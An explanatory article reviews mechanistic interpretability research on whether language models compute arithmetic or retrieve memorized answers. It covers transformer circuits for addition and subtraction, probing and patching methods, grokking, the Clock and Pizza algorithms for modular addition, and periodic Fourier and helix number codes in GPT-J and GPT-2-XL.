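# Do language models compute arithmetic or look it up? The mechanistic evidence

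## The question and how researchers test it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens, the units it reads and writes, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nobody programs arithmetic into such a network, yet many of them complete "36 + 59 =" with "95". In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) measured 97% accuracy on addition with numbers from 0 to 300 in Llama3-8B, an openly released model with eight billion parameters. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained network produce a behaviour, and how. Arithmetic suits it well because each problem has a definite right answer, and several quite different procedures would produce it.

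The question is about a single forward pass, which is one run of the network from input to a prediction of the next token. To produce longer outputs, the system samples a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, as *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) describes. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" can therefore use those partial results as input on the next pass. A model with a calculator tool only has to write the right request, and an outside program does the sum. Success in either case tells us little about how a network gets from "36 + 59 =" to "95" in one pass. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) calls answering in a single pass "mental math".

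### Stored, derived or combined

The simplest explanation is a lookup table, which stores a separate answer for each input and returns it without calculation. On this account, the network memorized "36 + 59 = 95" because it appeared in the training text, perhaps repeatedly. The table would have no entry for a sum that never appeared there, so the model should only be able to guess at unseen sums, and its wrong answers need not be related to the right ones. Researchers who examined the network should find no intermediate results, such as a units digit or a carry. Deleting whatever stores 36 + 59 should remove that answer without affecting 36 + 58.

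Alternatively, the network has a procedure, like the column addition that children learn, and applies it to any numbers it is given. It should do about as well on unseen sums as on familiar ones, at least within the range that the procedure covers. Its errors should have a pattern, such as answers that are too low by exactly 10 because the network dropped a carry. Its internal state should contain intermediate quantities, like the 15 from 6 + 9, and changing one of them should change the answer as the procedure predicts. Disabling a shared step should reduce accuracy on every sum that needs it.

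The network might instead store fragments much smaller than a whole sum and add their effects together. One fragment might be that 6 and 9 in the units place give an answer ending in 5. Another might be that a number in the thirties plus one in the fifties is around 90. The network could then solve new sums as long as it had learned their fragments. Wrong answers should fit some fragments and violate others, as 85 does by having the right last digit but the wrong size. The internal state should contain partial descriptions of the answer, with no fixed order of steps among them. Removing one fragment should lower accuracy on all the sums that share it, though often only a little, since the remaining fragments still favour the right answer.

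These predictions are hard to test. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and training text drawn from the web could well contain most of them, so high accuracy in that range is compatible with all of these explanations. The line between a procedure and a set of memorized fragments is also blurry, since a child who adds in columns has memorized 6 + 9, and researchers need to define both terms before they can use them to classify what a model does. Most of the evidence therefore comes from examining the network's internal workings.

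### "226 − 68 =" inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. Nikankin and colleagues follow the prompt "226 − 68 =" through the 32 layers of Llama3-8B. The model has a single token for each whole number from 0 to 1,000, so the prompt is four tokens: 226, the minus sign, 68 and the equals sign. (Qwen and Gemma split numbers into digits, as Mamidanna and colleagues point out, and findings about whole-number tokens may not carry over to them.)

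Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. At each token position, that vector is the start of the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, write the state at position *i* after layer *l* as

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

where *a* is what the attention heads add and *m* is what the MLP, or feed-forward block, adds. Since layers only add, whatever an early layer wrote remains available later unless something cancels it.

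Only attention heads copy information from one token position to another. Nikankin and colleagues found that six heads, together with the MLPs, are enough for subtraction. Three of the six are used in all four arithmetic operations. They copy information to the equals sign, one from the first operand, one from the operator and one from the second operand. The MLPs work on one position at a time. In the first layer, where each number is still processed separately, some MLP neurons respond to simple properties. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. From about layer 16 on, MLPs at the equals sign add vectors that make the answer more likely. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. If the model has computed 226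 − 68 correctly, 158 has the highest probability.

### An MLP neuron as a key and a value

An MLP layer holds thousands of neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed to treat each one as a pair of vectors, a key *k* and a value *v*. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for an incoming vector *x* is

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

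The product of *x* and the key measures how well the input matches a pattern. The function *f* turns that product into an activation, and the layer multiplies the value by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In the model the researchers studied, *f* sets negative products to zero. That model had 16 layers and was trained on Wikipedia text. The researchers sampled 160 keys and asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each key most. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", another to text ending in a time range. The values matched the words that followed such passages less closely. In the upper layers, a value's top word was the word that followed in up to 3.5% of cases, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from chance.

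The key-value formula holds for any feed-forward layer of this kind, whatever the layer is doing, so it isn't evidence of a lookup table, even though the word "memories" suggests one. A layer that stored whole sums would have one narrow key per pair of operands, with a value favouring that pair's answer. A layer that carried out a step of an algorithm could instead have broad, overlapping keys whose values add up to the right vector.

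Geva and colleagues' measurements point away from simple retrieval in most cases. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of passages the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. When a neuron's top word did match the layer's, the word was often very common or the passage very short, and Geva and colleagues suggest that single neurons may "cache" such patterns. For arithmetic, the answer therefore depends a lot on how broad the keys are. Nikankin and colleagues report keys that match simple numerical rules, such as a result between 150 and 180, which is much broader than one sum.

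### What each test can show

A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to read a quantity from a model's internal state. Nikankin and colleagues trained one for each layer and position of Llama3-8B to pick the correct answer from 1,000 candidates. On prompts held out from training, the probes succeeded only at the final position, and only from layer 16 on. This suggests that the answer appears there around layer 16, though it may be present earlier in a form that a simple probe can't read.

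A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of "leftover" information from earlier processing, which later computation never accesses. A flexible probe may also learn the task itself. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns that a nonlinear classifier can succeed by memorizing its training set. In arithmetic, if a vector contains both operands, a strong enough probe could learn to add them, and the researcher would report a sum that the network never computed. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points to causal methods for identifying which properties a model uses.

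The logit lens needs no training because it applies the model's own final readout to an intermediate state. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, used it on GPT-NeoX-20B. The correct answer emerged around layers 35 to 40 of 44 for sums up to 520, and as early as layer 26 for sums below 100. It is harder to interpret a number's absence from the lens's output. In 64% of cases, one operand appeared as the top candidate without the other, although a model needs both to add. They conjecture that the missing operand is present in some form that the readout does not pick up.

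Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to its average. If the answers collapse, either the model needed the component or the removal pushed the network into a state unlike any it normally has. Mamidanna and colleagues tested whether Llama-3-8B needs any exchange between tokens in its early layers to solve sums like A + B + C. They replaced each token's state after those layers with its average over prompts that had the same token in the same place and different numbers elsewhere. The circuit they built this way kept 99.5% of the model's correct answers. Four other ways of blocking the exchange, including averaging over random tokens, left none. A researcher who had tried only those four would have wrongly concluded that the model needed the early exchange. Ablation can also make an important component look unimportant, because removing it changes little if a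 second component can do the same job.

Activation patching replaces an internal state with the one from another prompt to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention. In an example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers save an activation from the Eiffel Tower run, then run the Colosseum prompt again with the saved activation in place. If the output shifts toward "Paris", that activation was sufficient, in that context, to produce the difference. The two prompts must differ in the information being traced, so two sums with the same operator cannot show where the operator's information goes.

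Patching can also test a theory about the format in which a model represents numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark used a formula to predict a number's internal vector, replaced the real vector with the predicted one, and measured how much the matching answer's score rose.

Tests like these yield a circuit, the subset of components that accounts for the model's behaviour on a task. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's performance that the circuit keeps when everything else is ablated. Nikankin and colleagues compute it as

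$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

Here *NL* is the correct answer's logit divided by the largest logit, *c* is the circuit, *M* is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every component set to its average. Their circuit for Llama3-8B scores 0.96, but it contains every MLP, so the score mostly supports the claim that a few heads are enough and doesn't show what the MLPs do. A high score on one type of prompt also does not reliably carry over to others. Mamidanna and colleagues define faithfulness differently, as the share of the model's correct answers that the circuit also gets right, so the two papers' scores can't be compared. Their circuit scored 1.000 on prompts like "The sum of A and B is" but 0.005 on a word problem about cookies, which the full model solved 99.8% of the time.

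### Where the answer takes shape

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used patching to draw the outline that later work has largely kept. They gave GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, questions of the form "How much is A plus B?". They saved activations from a question with result *r* and inserted them, one component at a time, into a question with result *r′*. Each component *z* then received a score for its indirect effect,

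$$IE(z) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P^*(r)}{P(r)} + \frac{P(r')}{P^*(r')}\right) - 1$$

where *P* and *P\** are the probabilities before and after the patch. The score rises as probability moves from *r′* to *r*. It was high for the first MLP at the operand tokens, for attention in layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and for the MLPs around layer 20 at the last token.

A component could score high merely because it carries the operands, so the researchers repeated the experiment with pairs of questions that share a result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With these pairs, patching a component that carries the operands still disturbs the model, but patching one that carries the result should do almost nothing. In GPT-J, the share of the total MLP effect (on a logarithmic scale) that came from last-token MLPs in the upper half of the model fell from 40.2% in the original experiment to 4.4% when the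 result was held fixed. In Pythia 2.8B, it fell from 43.2% to 5.8%. The pattern of effects across the attention layers was roughly the same in both versions. These results suggest that attention heads carry the operands to the last position, where middle and late MLPs produce the result.

Later experiments locate the transfer of information to the last token more precisely, at least in Llama. In *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) copied the last token's state from one three-digit addition into another. This never transferred the answer at layers up to 16 and always did from layer 17 on. Switching off all attention from layer 18 upward preserved at least 99.9% of correct answers, while switching it off from layer 17 upward destroyed nearly all of them. Mamidanna and colleagues found that the operands reach the last token in only two layers, 16 and 17 in Yan's numbering (15 and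 16 when counted from zero). The boundary is less sharp in GPT-J and Pythia, where the transfer takes seven or eight layers and the best circuits preserve only 62% to 65% of correct additions.

The division of labour also seems to appear in models that are better at arithmetic. Baeumel and colleagues found it in GPT-NeoX-20B but not in GPT-2 XL, which cannot do the sums. Stolfo and colleagues saw the late-MLP site emerge in Pythia 2.8B when they trained it further on three-operand questions, which raised its accuracy to about 40%.

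Stored answers could also explain the difference they found between arithmetic and factual recall in GPT-J. When the model recalls a fact, such as which country Paris is the capital of, the same late MLPs account for only 4.2% of the effect, and the main site is in early MLPs at the subject's name. A fact of this kind depends on one subject, so the network can retrieve it at the subject's position. An entry for 226 − 68 depends on two numbers and an operator, so even a network that had memorized every difference would have to bring all three to one place before it could retrieve the answer.

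The rest of the outline also fits all three explanations. A table of answers, a subtraction procedure and a collection of fragments would each receive operands from the attention heads and output a result through the late MLPs, and each would pass the test with matched results. Patching whole layers shows where the model produces the answer. To learn how, researchers have to describe the vector for 226 and what individual neurons do to it, which is much easier in a network small enough to analyze completely.

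## Small networks that pass from memorized sums to an algorithm

Modular addition keeps only the remainder of a sum after division by a fixed number *p*, the modulus. On a clock, where *p* = 12, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. Studying this task avoids most of the doubts about how a language model completes "36 + 59 =". There are exactly *p* × *p* possible sums, and researchers choose which ones go into the training set, so they know the network was not trained on the others. They usually give each number its own arbitrary symbol, which means the input contains no digits and nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7. Because totals wrap around, the size of the numbers is a poor guide to the answer. A transformer with a single layer can learn the task, which makes it feasible to check a proposed mechanism against every weight and every possible input.

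### Delayed generalization

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters on part of an operation's table and tested it on the rest. In their best-known run, they trained it on half the table for division modulo 97. The network got nearly all of the training problems right within 1,000 steps (weight updates). On the other half of the table, it did little better than guessing for 100,000 steps and came close to perfect accuracy only near step one million. They called this delayed generalization "grokking".

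The delay depends on how much of the table the network is trained on. With plenty of data, accuracy on seen and unseen problems rises together. For one operation, when the training set was close to the minimum, at about 25% to 30% of the table, removing another 1% of the table lengthened the median time to generalization by 40% to 50%. On some operations, the network never generalized within the allotted training. One was *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, where it failed even with 95% of the table, and Power and colleagues concluded that it had effectively just memorized its training set.

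A late jump in accuracy doesn't show what changed inside a network, so evidence that it learned an algorithm has to come from its internals. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same jump on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which has no layers where an algorithm could form.

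### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon reached 100% accuracy on the training sums. Accuracy on the unseen sums stayed low until around epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), then rose to nearly 100%. They concluded that the trained network adds by rotation, a method that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later named the Clock algorithm in *The Clock and the Pizza*.

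The network first places each number on a circle. For a whole number *k*, the frequency, the number *a* goes to the angle 2π*ka*/*p*, and the embedding (the vector with which a token enters the network) holds the cosine and sine of that angle. Turning through the angle for *a* and then through the angle for *b* ends at the angle for *a* + *b*, and a full turn changes nothing, so the wrap-around comes for free. With *w* = 2π*k*/*p*, the network can find the cosine and sine of the combined angle from the standard product formulas:

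$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

The two embeddings supply every factor on the right-hand side, but each term multiplies a factor from *a* by one from *b*, and a layer that only adds vectors cannot do that. An attention head can, because it multiplies the vector it copies by an attention weight that also depends on the tokens. In Nanda and colleagues' network, the attention and MLP layers produce these terms together.

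The network then has to score every candidate answer *c*. A third formula gives

$$\cos w(a+b-c) = \cos w(a+b)\cos wc + \sin w(a+b)\sin wc$$

For a given candidate, cos *wc* and sin *wc* are constants, so the output weights can hold them and this step is just a weighted sum. The network adds up the results for several frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

When *c* is the right answer, *a* + *b* − *c* is a multiple of *p* and every cosine equals 1. For any other candidate, at least some of the cosines are less than 1.

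For example, 9 + 8 is 17, which is 4 modulo 13. At frequency 1, neighbouring numbers are 27.7° apart. The number 9 is at 249.2°, with cosine −0.355 and sine −0.935, and 8 is at 221.5°, with cosine −0.749 and sine −0.663. The product formulas give a cosine of 0.265 − 0.620 = −0.355 and a sine of 0.700 + 0.235 = 0.935. This point is at 110.8°, the position of 4, so candidate 4 scores 1. Candidates 3 and 5 are one position away and score cos 27.7°, or 0.885, only about 0.11 less than the right answer.

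Adding frequency 3 separates the right answer, 4, from the closest wrong answers, 3 and 5. Successive numbers are 83.1° apart on this second circle, so 3 and 5 score only 0.12 there. Their total over both frequencies is about 1.01, against 2 for the right answer, a lead of about 0.99. 0 and 8 sit next to 4 on the second circle and score 0.885, but they score −0.355 on the first.

A few frequencies go a long way even when the table is large. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that with *m* frequencies chosen at random, the right answer leads every rival by more than δ*m* with probability at least ρ, provided that

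$$m > \frac{2\ln p - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}$$

For *p* = 113, six random frequencies give at least a 90% chance of a lead greater than a tenth of the maximum score. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of *p*, and McCracken and colleagues found roughly this growth in the networks they trained.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

Nanda and colleagues broke the embedding weights down into waves of every frequency from 1 to 56. Only six frequencies had a sizeable share, and the later parts of the network made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The map from MLP neurons to logits reduced almost entirely to ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five. The researchers measured the neurons' activity along each direction for every pair of inputs. The results matched cos *w*(*a* + *b*) or sin *w*(*a* + *b*), with 93% to 98% of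 the variance explained. The Clock algorithm requires these intermediate quantities, whereas looking up answers in a table would not.

Ablations showed that the network relies on the five frequencies. Removing any one of them from the logits sharply raised the loss, which is low when the right answers get high probability. Removing everything else from the logits lowered the loss by 70%, so the remainder was mostly noise. Deleting the ten directions from the MLP's output raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than a uniform guess among 113 answers.

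They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas, each built from sines and cosines of a single frequency. Accuracy did not change, and the loss rose by 3%. This test is much more demanding than the one the Llama3-8B subtraction circuit passed, which left the MLPs intact.

### From the table to the rotation

Because the finished network uses only five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues could look for them in earlier versions of the network. They tracked restricted loss, which measures how well the network does when only those five frequencies remain in its logits, and excluded loss, which measures how well it does on the training sums when those frequencies are removed.

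Until epoch 1,400, excluded loss fell along with training loss, so the network was getting the training sums right without the periodic mechanism. It did badly on unseen sums, as a lookup table would. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, accuracy hardly moved on either set, but excluded loss rose because the network was coming to depend on the five frequencies for sums it had already memorized. Restricted loss began to fall in the same period. The loss on unseen sums dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, while the total size of the weights shrank quickly. Most of the algorithm was therefore in place before the sudden improvement. Its effect was presumably hidden because the memorized part was still adding wrong scores on unseen sums.

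Nanda and colleagues attribute the switch to weight decay, a training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The rotation solves the whole table with smaller weights than memorization needs for a third of it, so weight decay favours the rotation. Their networks never generalized without weight decay or some other form of regularization (a constraint that favours simpler solutions). Weight decay can't fully explain the delay, though, because Power and colleagues ran their division experiment without it.

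*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a later account by Varma and colleagues (2023), in which a memorizing circuit competes with a generalizing one and weight decay favours the more efficient of the two. That account led them to predict, and then observe, "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalized returns to memorization after further training on too few examples. Networks therefore don't always outgrow a memorized table, because it is the more efficient solution when there is little enough data.

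### The Pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues tested whether networks always learn the Clock algorithm. They trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59, one standard and one with every attention weight fixed at a constant. The second kind can't use attention to multiply, but it still learned the task perfectly, using a different method that they called the Pizza algorithm.

Both networks put numbers on circles. The constant-attention network then averages the two vectors, which gives the midpoint of the line between them, somewhere inside the circle:

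$$\tfrac12(E_a + E_b) = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Here *E*<sub>a</sub> and *E*<sub>b</sub> are the embeddings. The midpoint lies at half the angle of *a* + *b*, so all pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network doubles the midpoint's angle to recover the full angle. For 9 and 8 modulo 13, the midpoint lies at 235.4°, and twice that is 470.8°, or 110.8° after a full turn, which is again the position of 4. The network can double the angle without multiplying inputs, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*. An MLP can compute the absolute value of *x* with two neurons that set negative inputs to zero, by giving one *x* and the other −*x* and adding their outputs.

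The resulting score has a factor that the Clock's score lacks:

$$\text{logit}(c) \propto \sum_k \left|\cos\frac{\pi k(a-b)}{p}\right| \cos\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{p}$$

This factor makes the algorithm weak when two numbers sit nearly opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre and its direction is hard to read. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 both fall at the centre, although the answers differ. Modulo 13 at frequency 1, the factor is 0.97 for 9 + 8 but only 0.12 for 9 + 3. At frequency 3 it is 0.35 for 9 + 3, so using several circles partly offsets the weakness.

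This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the two algorithms apart. The right answer's logit depended strongly on the difference *a* − *b* in the constant-attention network, but not in the standard one. When they kept only three circles in each network's embedding, the Clock network still answered every sum correctly, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%. With one circle left, the Pizza network scored 32.8% overall and failed completely at particular values of *a* − *b*. When they mixed constant and learned attention in varying proportions, networks switched from one algorithm to the other at a fairly sharp threshold, which depended on the network's width.

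Many networks fitted neither description neatly. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had embeddings that formed clean circles. In others, the embeddings lay along lines or three-dimensional curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later work.

### How the MLP doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues confirmed the doubling step by running the MLP on every input, without working out how a few hundred neurons produce it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained it as numerical integration, the method of estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. They found that nearly every neuron works at one main frequency and has its own phase φ, an offset that determines where on the circle it responds most. The neuron's effect on the logits follows a wave of the same frequency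 with an offset of 2φ. If there were infinitely many neurons with evenly spread phases, their sum would be an integral with an exact value:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{w}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos w(a+b-c)$$

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero. Each neuron supplies one rectangle in a sum that approximates an integral. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, which had 512 neurons and four main frequencies, this sum differed from the true integral by 3% to 5%. Of the 151 networks they trained, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 networks, the error was below 10% for 82% of the frequencies.

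Yip and colleagues also found that the logits of the network they studied closely fit the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained against 86%, so a researcher who looked only at the outputs would have called it a Clock. The Clock formula fits better because each neuron also responds weakly at twice its main frequency. This adds a term proportional to −cos *w*(*a* − *b*) cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which favours the right answer exactly when the two numbers are opposite each other and the main term fails.

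### One algorithm or two?

McCracken and colleagues argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one procedure, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the original theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A neuron whose response follows a wave can provide similar information. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the wave repeats every six numbers, so the neuron responds equally to all numbers with the same remainder after division by 6. With modulus 67, the wave repeats about every 6.09 numbers, so the neuron responds to numbers that almost share a remainder. Each frequency gives some candidate answers higher scores than others, and the right answer is the one that scores high at every frequency.

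They trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In most configurations, they could replace the first layer's neurons with plain waves without losing accuracy, but deeper transformer layers needed extra terms. They also reported that networks can learn a solution with very few frequencies or with all of them, depending on depth and on whether the embeddings are trainable. The researchers did not know why.

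Whether Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm seems to depend on how detailed the description is. They do differ in that pairs of opposite numbers cause trouble for only one of them. The description they share is closer to combining fragments than the word "algorithm" suggests, because each neuron only supports a set of candidate answers, and the final answer comes from where those sets overlap. But the sets all follow from one formula, and a handful of frequencies covers the whole addition table.

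### Binary sums and sums with variables

Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a transformer with 701,000 parameters on ordinary addition and multiplication of numbers from 0 to 127, written in binary with one token per digit. The model produced its answer one digit per pass, lowest digit first. The training set contained three quarters of the 16,384 possible pairs. The model learned addition in under 50 epochs and multiplication in about 250, with almost perfect accuracy on unseen pairs. Accuracy on those pairs rose without lagging behind training accuracy.

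As a control, they kept the inputs from the addition task but replaced each answer with random digits, so the network could only memorize. After 1,000 epochs, it had learned 87.8% of the training set but did not generalize to other inputs. For this network, at least, memorizing a table of answers was much harder than learning to add.

Maltoni and Ferrara think the network converts the digits into an internal code for each number's value, fits a smooth function to those values, and converts the result back into digits. To test this, they withheld every pair in which both numbers lay between 32 and 95. Accuracy on those pairs was about 94% for both addition and multiplication. When they withheld an equally large set of pairs with similar digit patterns but scattered values, accuracy was 100% for addition and 97.5% for multiplication. A lookup table would have failed on both sets. The lower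 accuracy on the first set is consistent with fitting a smooth function to data with a gap, but it could also reflect missing combinations of digits, because the numbers from 32 to 95 are exactly those whose two highest binary digits differ.

Sums with variables test whether a network can use one addition mechanism for differently worded problems. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on addition modulo 59 in which either number could be replaced by a letter defined earlier, as in "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19". They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training in every form, so if 1 + 3 was missing, "c + 3" with c = 1 was missing too. The network scored 99.4% on the withheld sums.

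Attention looked up each letter's value and brought the two numbers' vectors to the last position, where the MLP received roughly their sum. This input was almost the same whether the problem contained letters or numbers. When Exoo and colleagues fed the sum of two numbers' vectors directly into the MLP, skipping the letter lookup, the MLP and output weights gave the right answer for 99.94% of all pairs. The neurons' inputs were sums of two waves, as in the Pizza algorithm. The network learned plain addition first and the letters afterwards.

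The accuracy on withheld sums, together with the waves, is evidence of a procedure. One shared MLP alone does not rule out a lookup table. Exoo and colleagues analyzed the internals of only one training run, though they expect the result to hold for others.

### Why the result does not carry over to language models

The modular addition experiments show that a transformer can do the same task by memorizing answers or by using an algorithm. Nanda and colleagues' network first memorized the answers and later computed them, with a period in between when it did some of both. Its accuracy on the training sums was perfect for most of this change, but the change was visible in measurements of the five frequencies the algorithm uses. A network trained only to predict the next token therefore isn't necessarily retrieving stored answers.

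We can't assume that a language model adds by rotation, because it learns arithmetic under very different conditions. Nanda and colleagues' network went through the same 3,800 or so sums 40,000 times, under strong weight decay and with nothing else to learn, whereas a language model learns from scattered examples alongside everything else in its training text. Even in small networks, fixing the attention weights was enough to replace the Clock with the Pizza, so there is little reason to expect the same mechanism when training differs this much. Large models may also use several mechanisms at once. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) reviews evidence that their outputs come from parallel mechanisms of uneven reliability, which can reinforce or override one another.

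Modular addition is also a different task from ordinary addition. Rotation suits modular addition because a full turn of the circle leaves the answer unchanged. In ordinary addition, a circle with period 100 gives 95 and 195 the same position, so a model would need other periods or a separate code for size. Maltoni and Ferrara raise a related objection, questioning whether the modular mechanism is an algorithm at all, because the weights approximate the formulas for one modulus and don't work for another. Kantamneni and Tegmark nevertheless claim, based on evidence from models trained on text, that language models use a form of the Clock for ordinary sums.

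## Periodic number codes in models trained on text

A language model could use the Clock algorithm only if its internal vectors placed numbers on circles, as the embeddings of the small networks do. Researchers call each circle, with its cosine and sine directions, a Fourier feature. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 have the same position.

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for these features in GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on sums of numbers up to 260 in phrasings such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then solved 99.74% of the sums held back for testing.

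### Size and remainders in GPT-2-XL

The researchers first used the logit lens to read the model's top candidate at each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, the candidate was rarely exactly right but often within 10 of the answer. They took this as a sign of calculation, since a stored answer should appear all at once. This is fairly weak evidence, because a model that combined many stored fragments would also approach the answer gradually.

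They then measured how much each attention and MLP layer raised the score of every candidate number. For 15 + 93, some layers favoured all numbers close to 108, while others favoured numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by a fixed number, such as 2. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and attention in layer 40 raised the scores of numbers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by 5 or 10.

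A Fourier transform splits such scores into waves of different periods. Among the short waves, the largest had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 repeats twice every five numbers, so, like the wave of period 5, it depends only on the remainder after division by 5. The long waves gave the answer's approximate size. When the researchers kept only the wave of period 520, the model's answers scattered around the right ones and about 96.5% were wrong. When they kept only the wave of period 2, the model's answers were correctly odd or even 99.59% of the time.

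To test whether the model needs both kinds of wave, they removed one kind at a time from the layers' outputs, separating the two at a period of about 10. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Layers filtered | Without long waves | Without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| MLP | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the MLPs, the model's answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without short waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. The MLPs also contribute to the remainders. Removing their short waves lowers accuracy by less than two points when attention is intact, but by about 51 points when attention's short waves have already been removed.

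### Training without text

Zhou and colleagues also trained GPT-2-XL on the same sums from random starting weights, so it had never seen ordinary text. It reached 94.44% accuracy on the test sums with no sign of Fourier features, and its answers were always within 2 of the correct one. A network can therefore generalize to most unseen sums by estimating size alone, but it lacks the precision to separate neighbouring numbers reliably.

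The benefit of training on text seems to come largely from the token embeddings. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, scored 53.95% when trained from scratch. When the researchers gave it embeddings from a model trained on text, froze them and trained everything else from random weights, it reached 100% in all five runs. This doesn't show that the periodic part of the embeddings caused the improvement, because the model also received whatever else the embeddings contain about numbers.

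Fine-tuning on sums could have created the mechanism in GPT-2-XL, so the researchers also tested GPT-J and Phi-2, which had not been fine-tuned on sums, by putting four worked examples in the prompt. The same short periods stood out in the outputs of these models' layers. Among wrong answers, 93% of GPT-J's and 73% of Phi-2's were off by a multiple of 10, as were all of those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals the researchers could not inspect.

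### The helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only models that had no extra training on sums. They tested them on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. They studied GPT-J most closely because its MLPs have a simpler design.

After GPT-J's first layer, the vectors for number tokens had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10. They also had a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 lie roughly in order on a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the two in one formula for the vector of a number *a*:

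$$\mathrm{helix}(a) = C\,B(a)^{T}$$

$$B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_k}\right]$$

The raised *T* after *B*(*a*) only turns the list into a column, and the numbered *T*s are the periods. With one circle and one line, the numbers would wind around like a coiled spring, so this is called a helix representation. The full version has the line and four circles, with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, so *B* contains nine values. The matrix *C*, which the researchers fitted to the data, spreads those nine values over the 4,096 entries of the model's vector. They chose the period 100 partly because the wave with that period was large and partly because people count in base 10.

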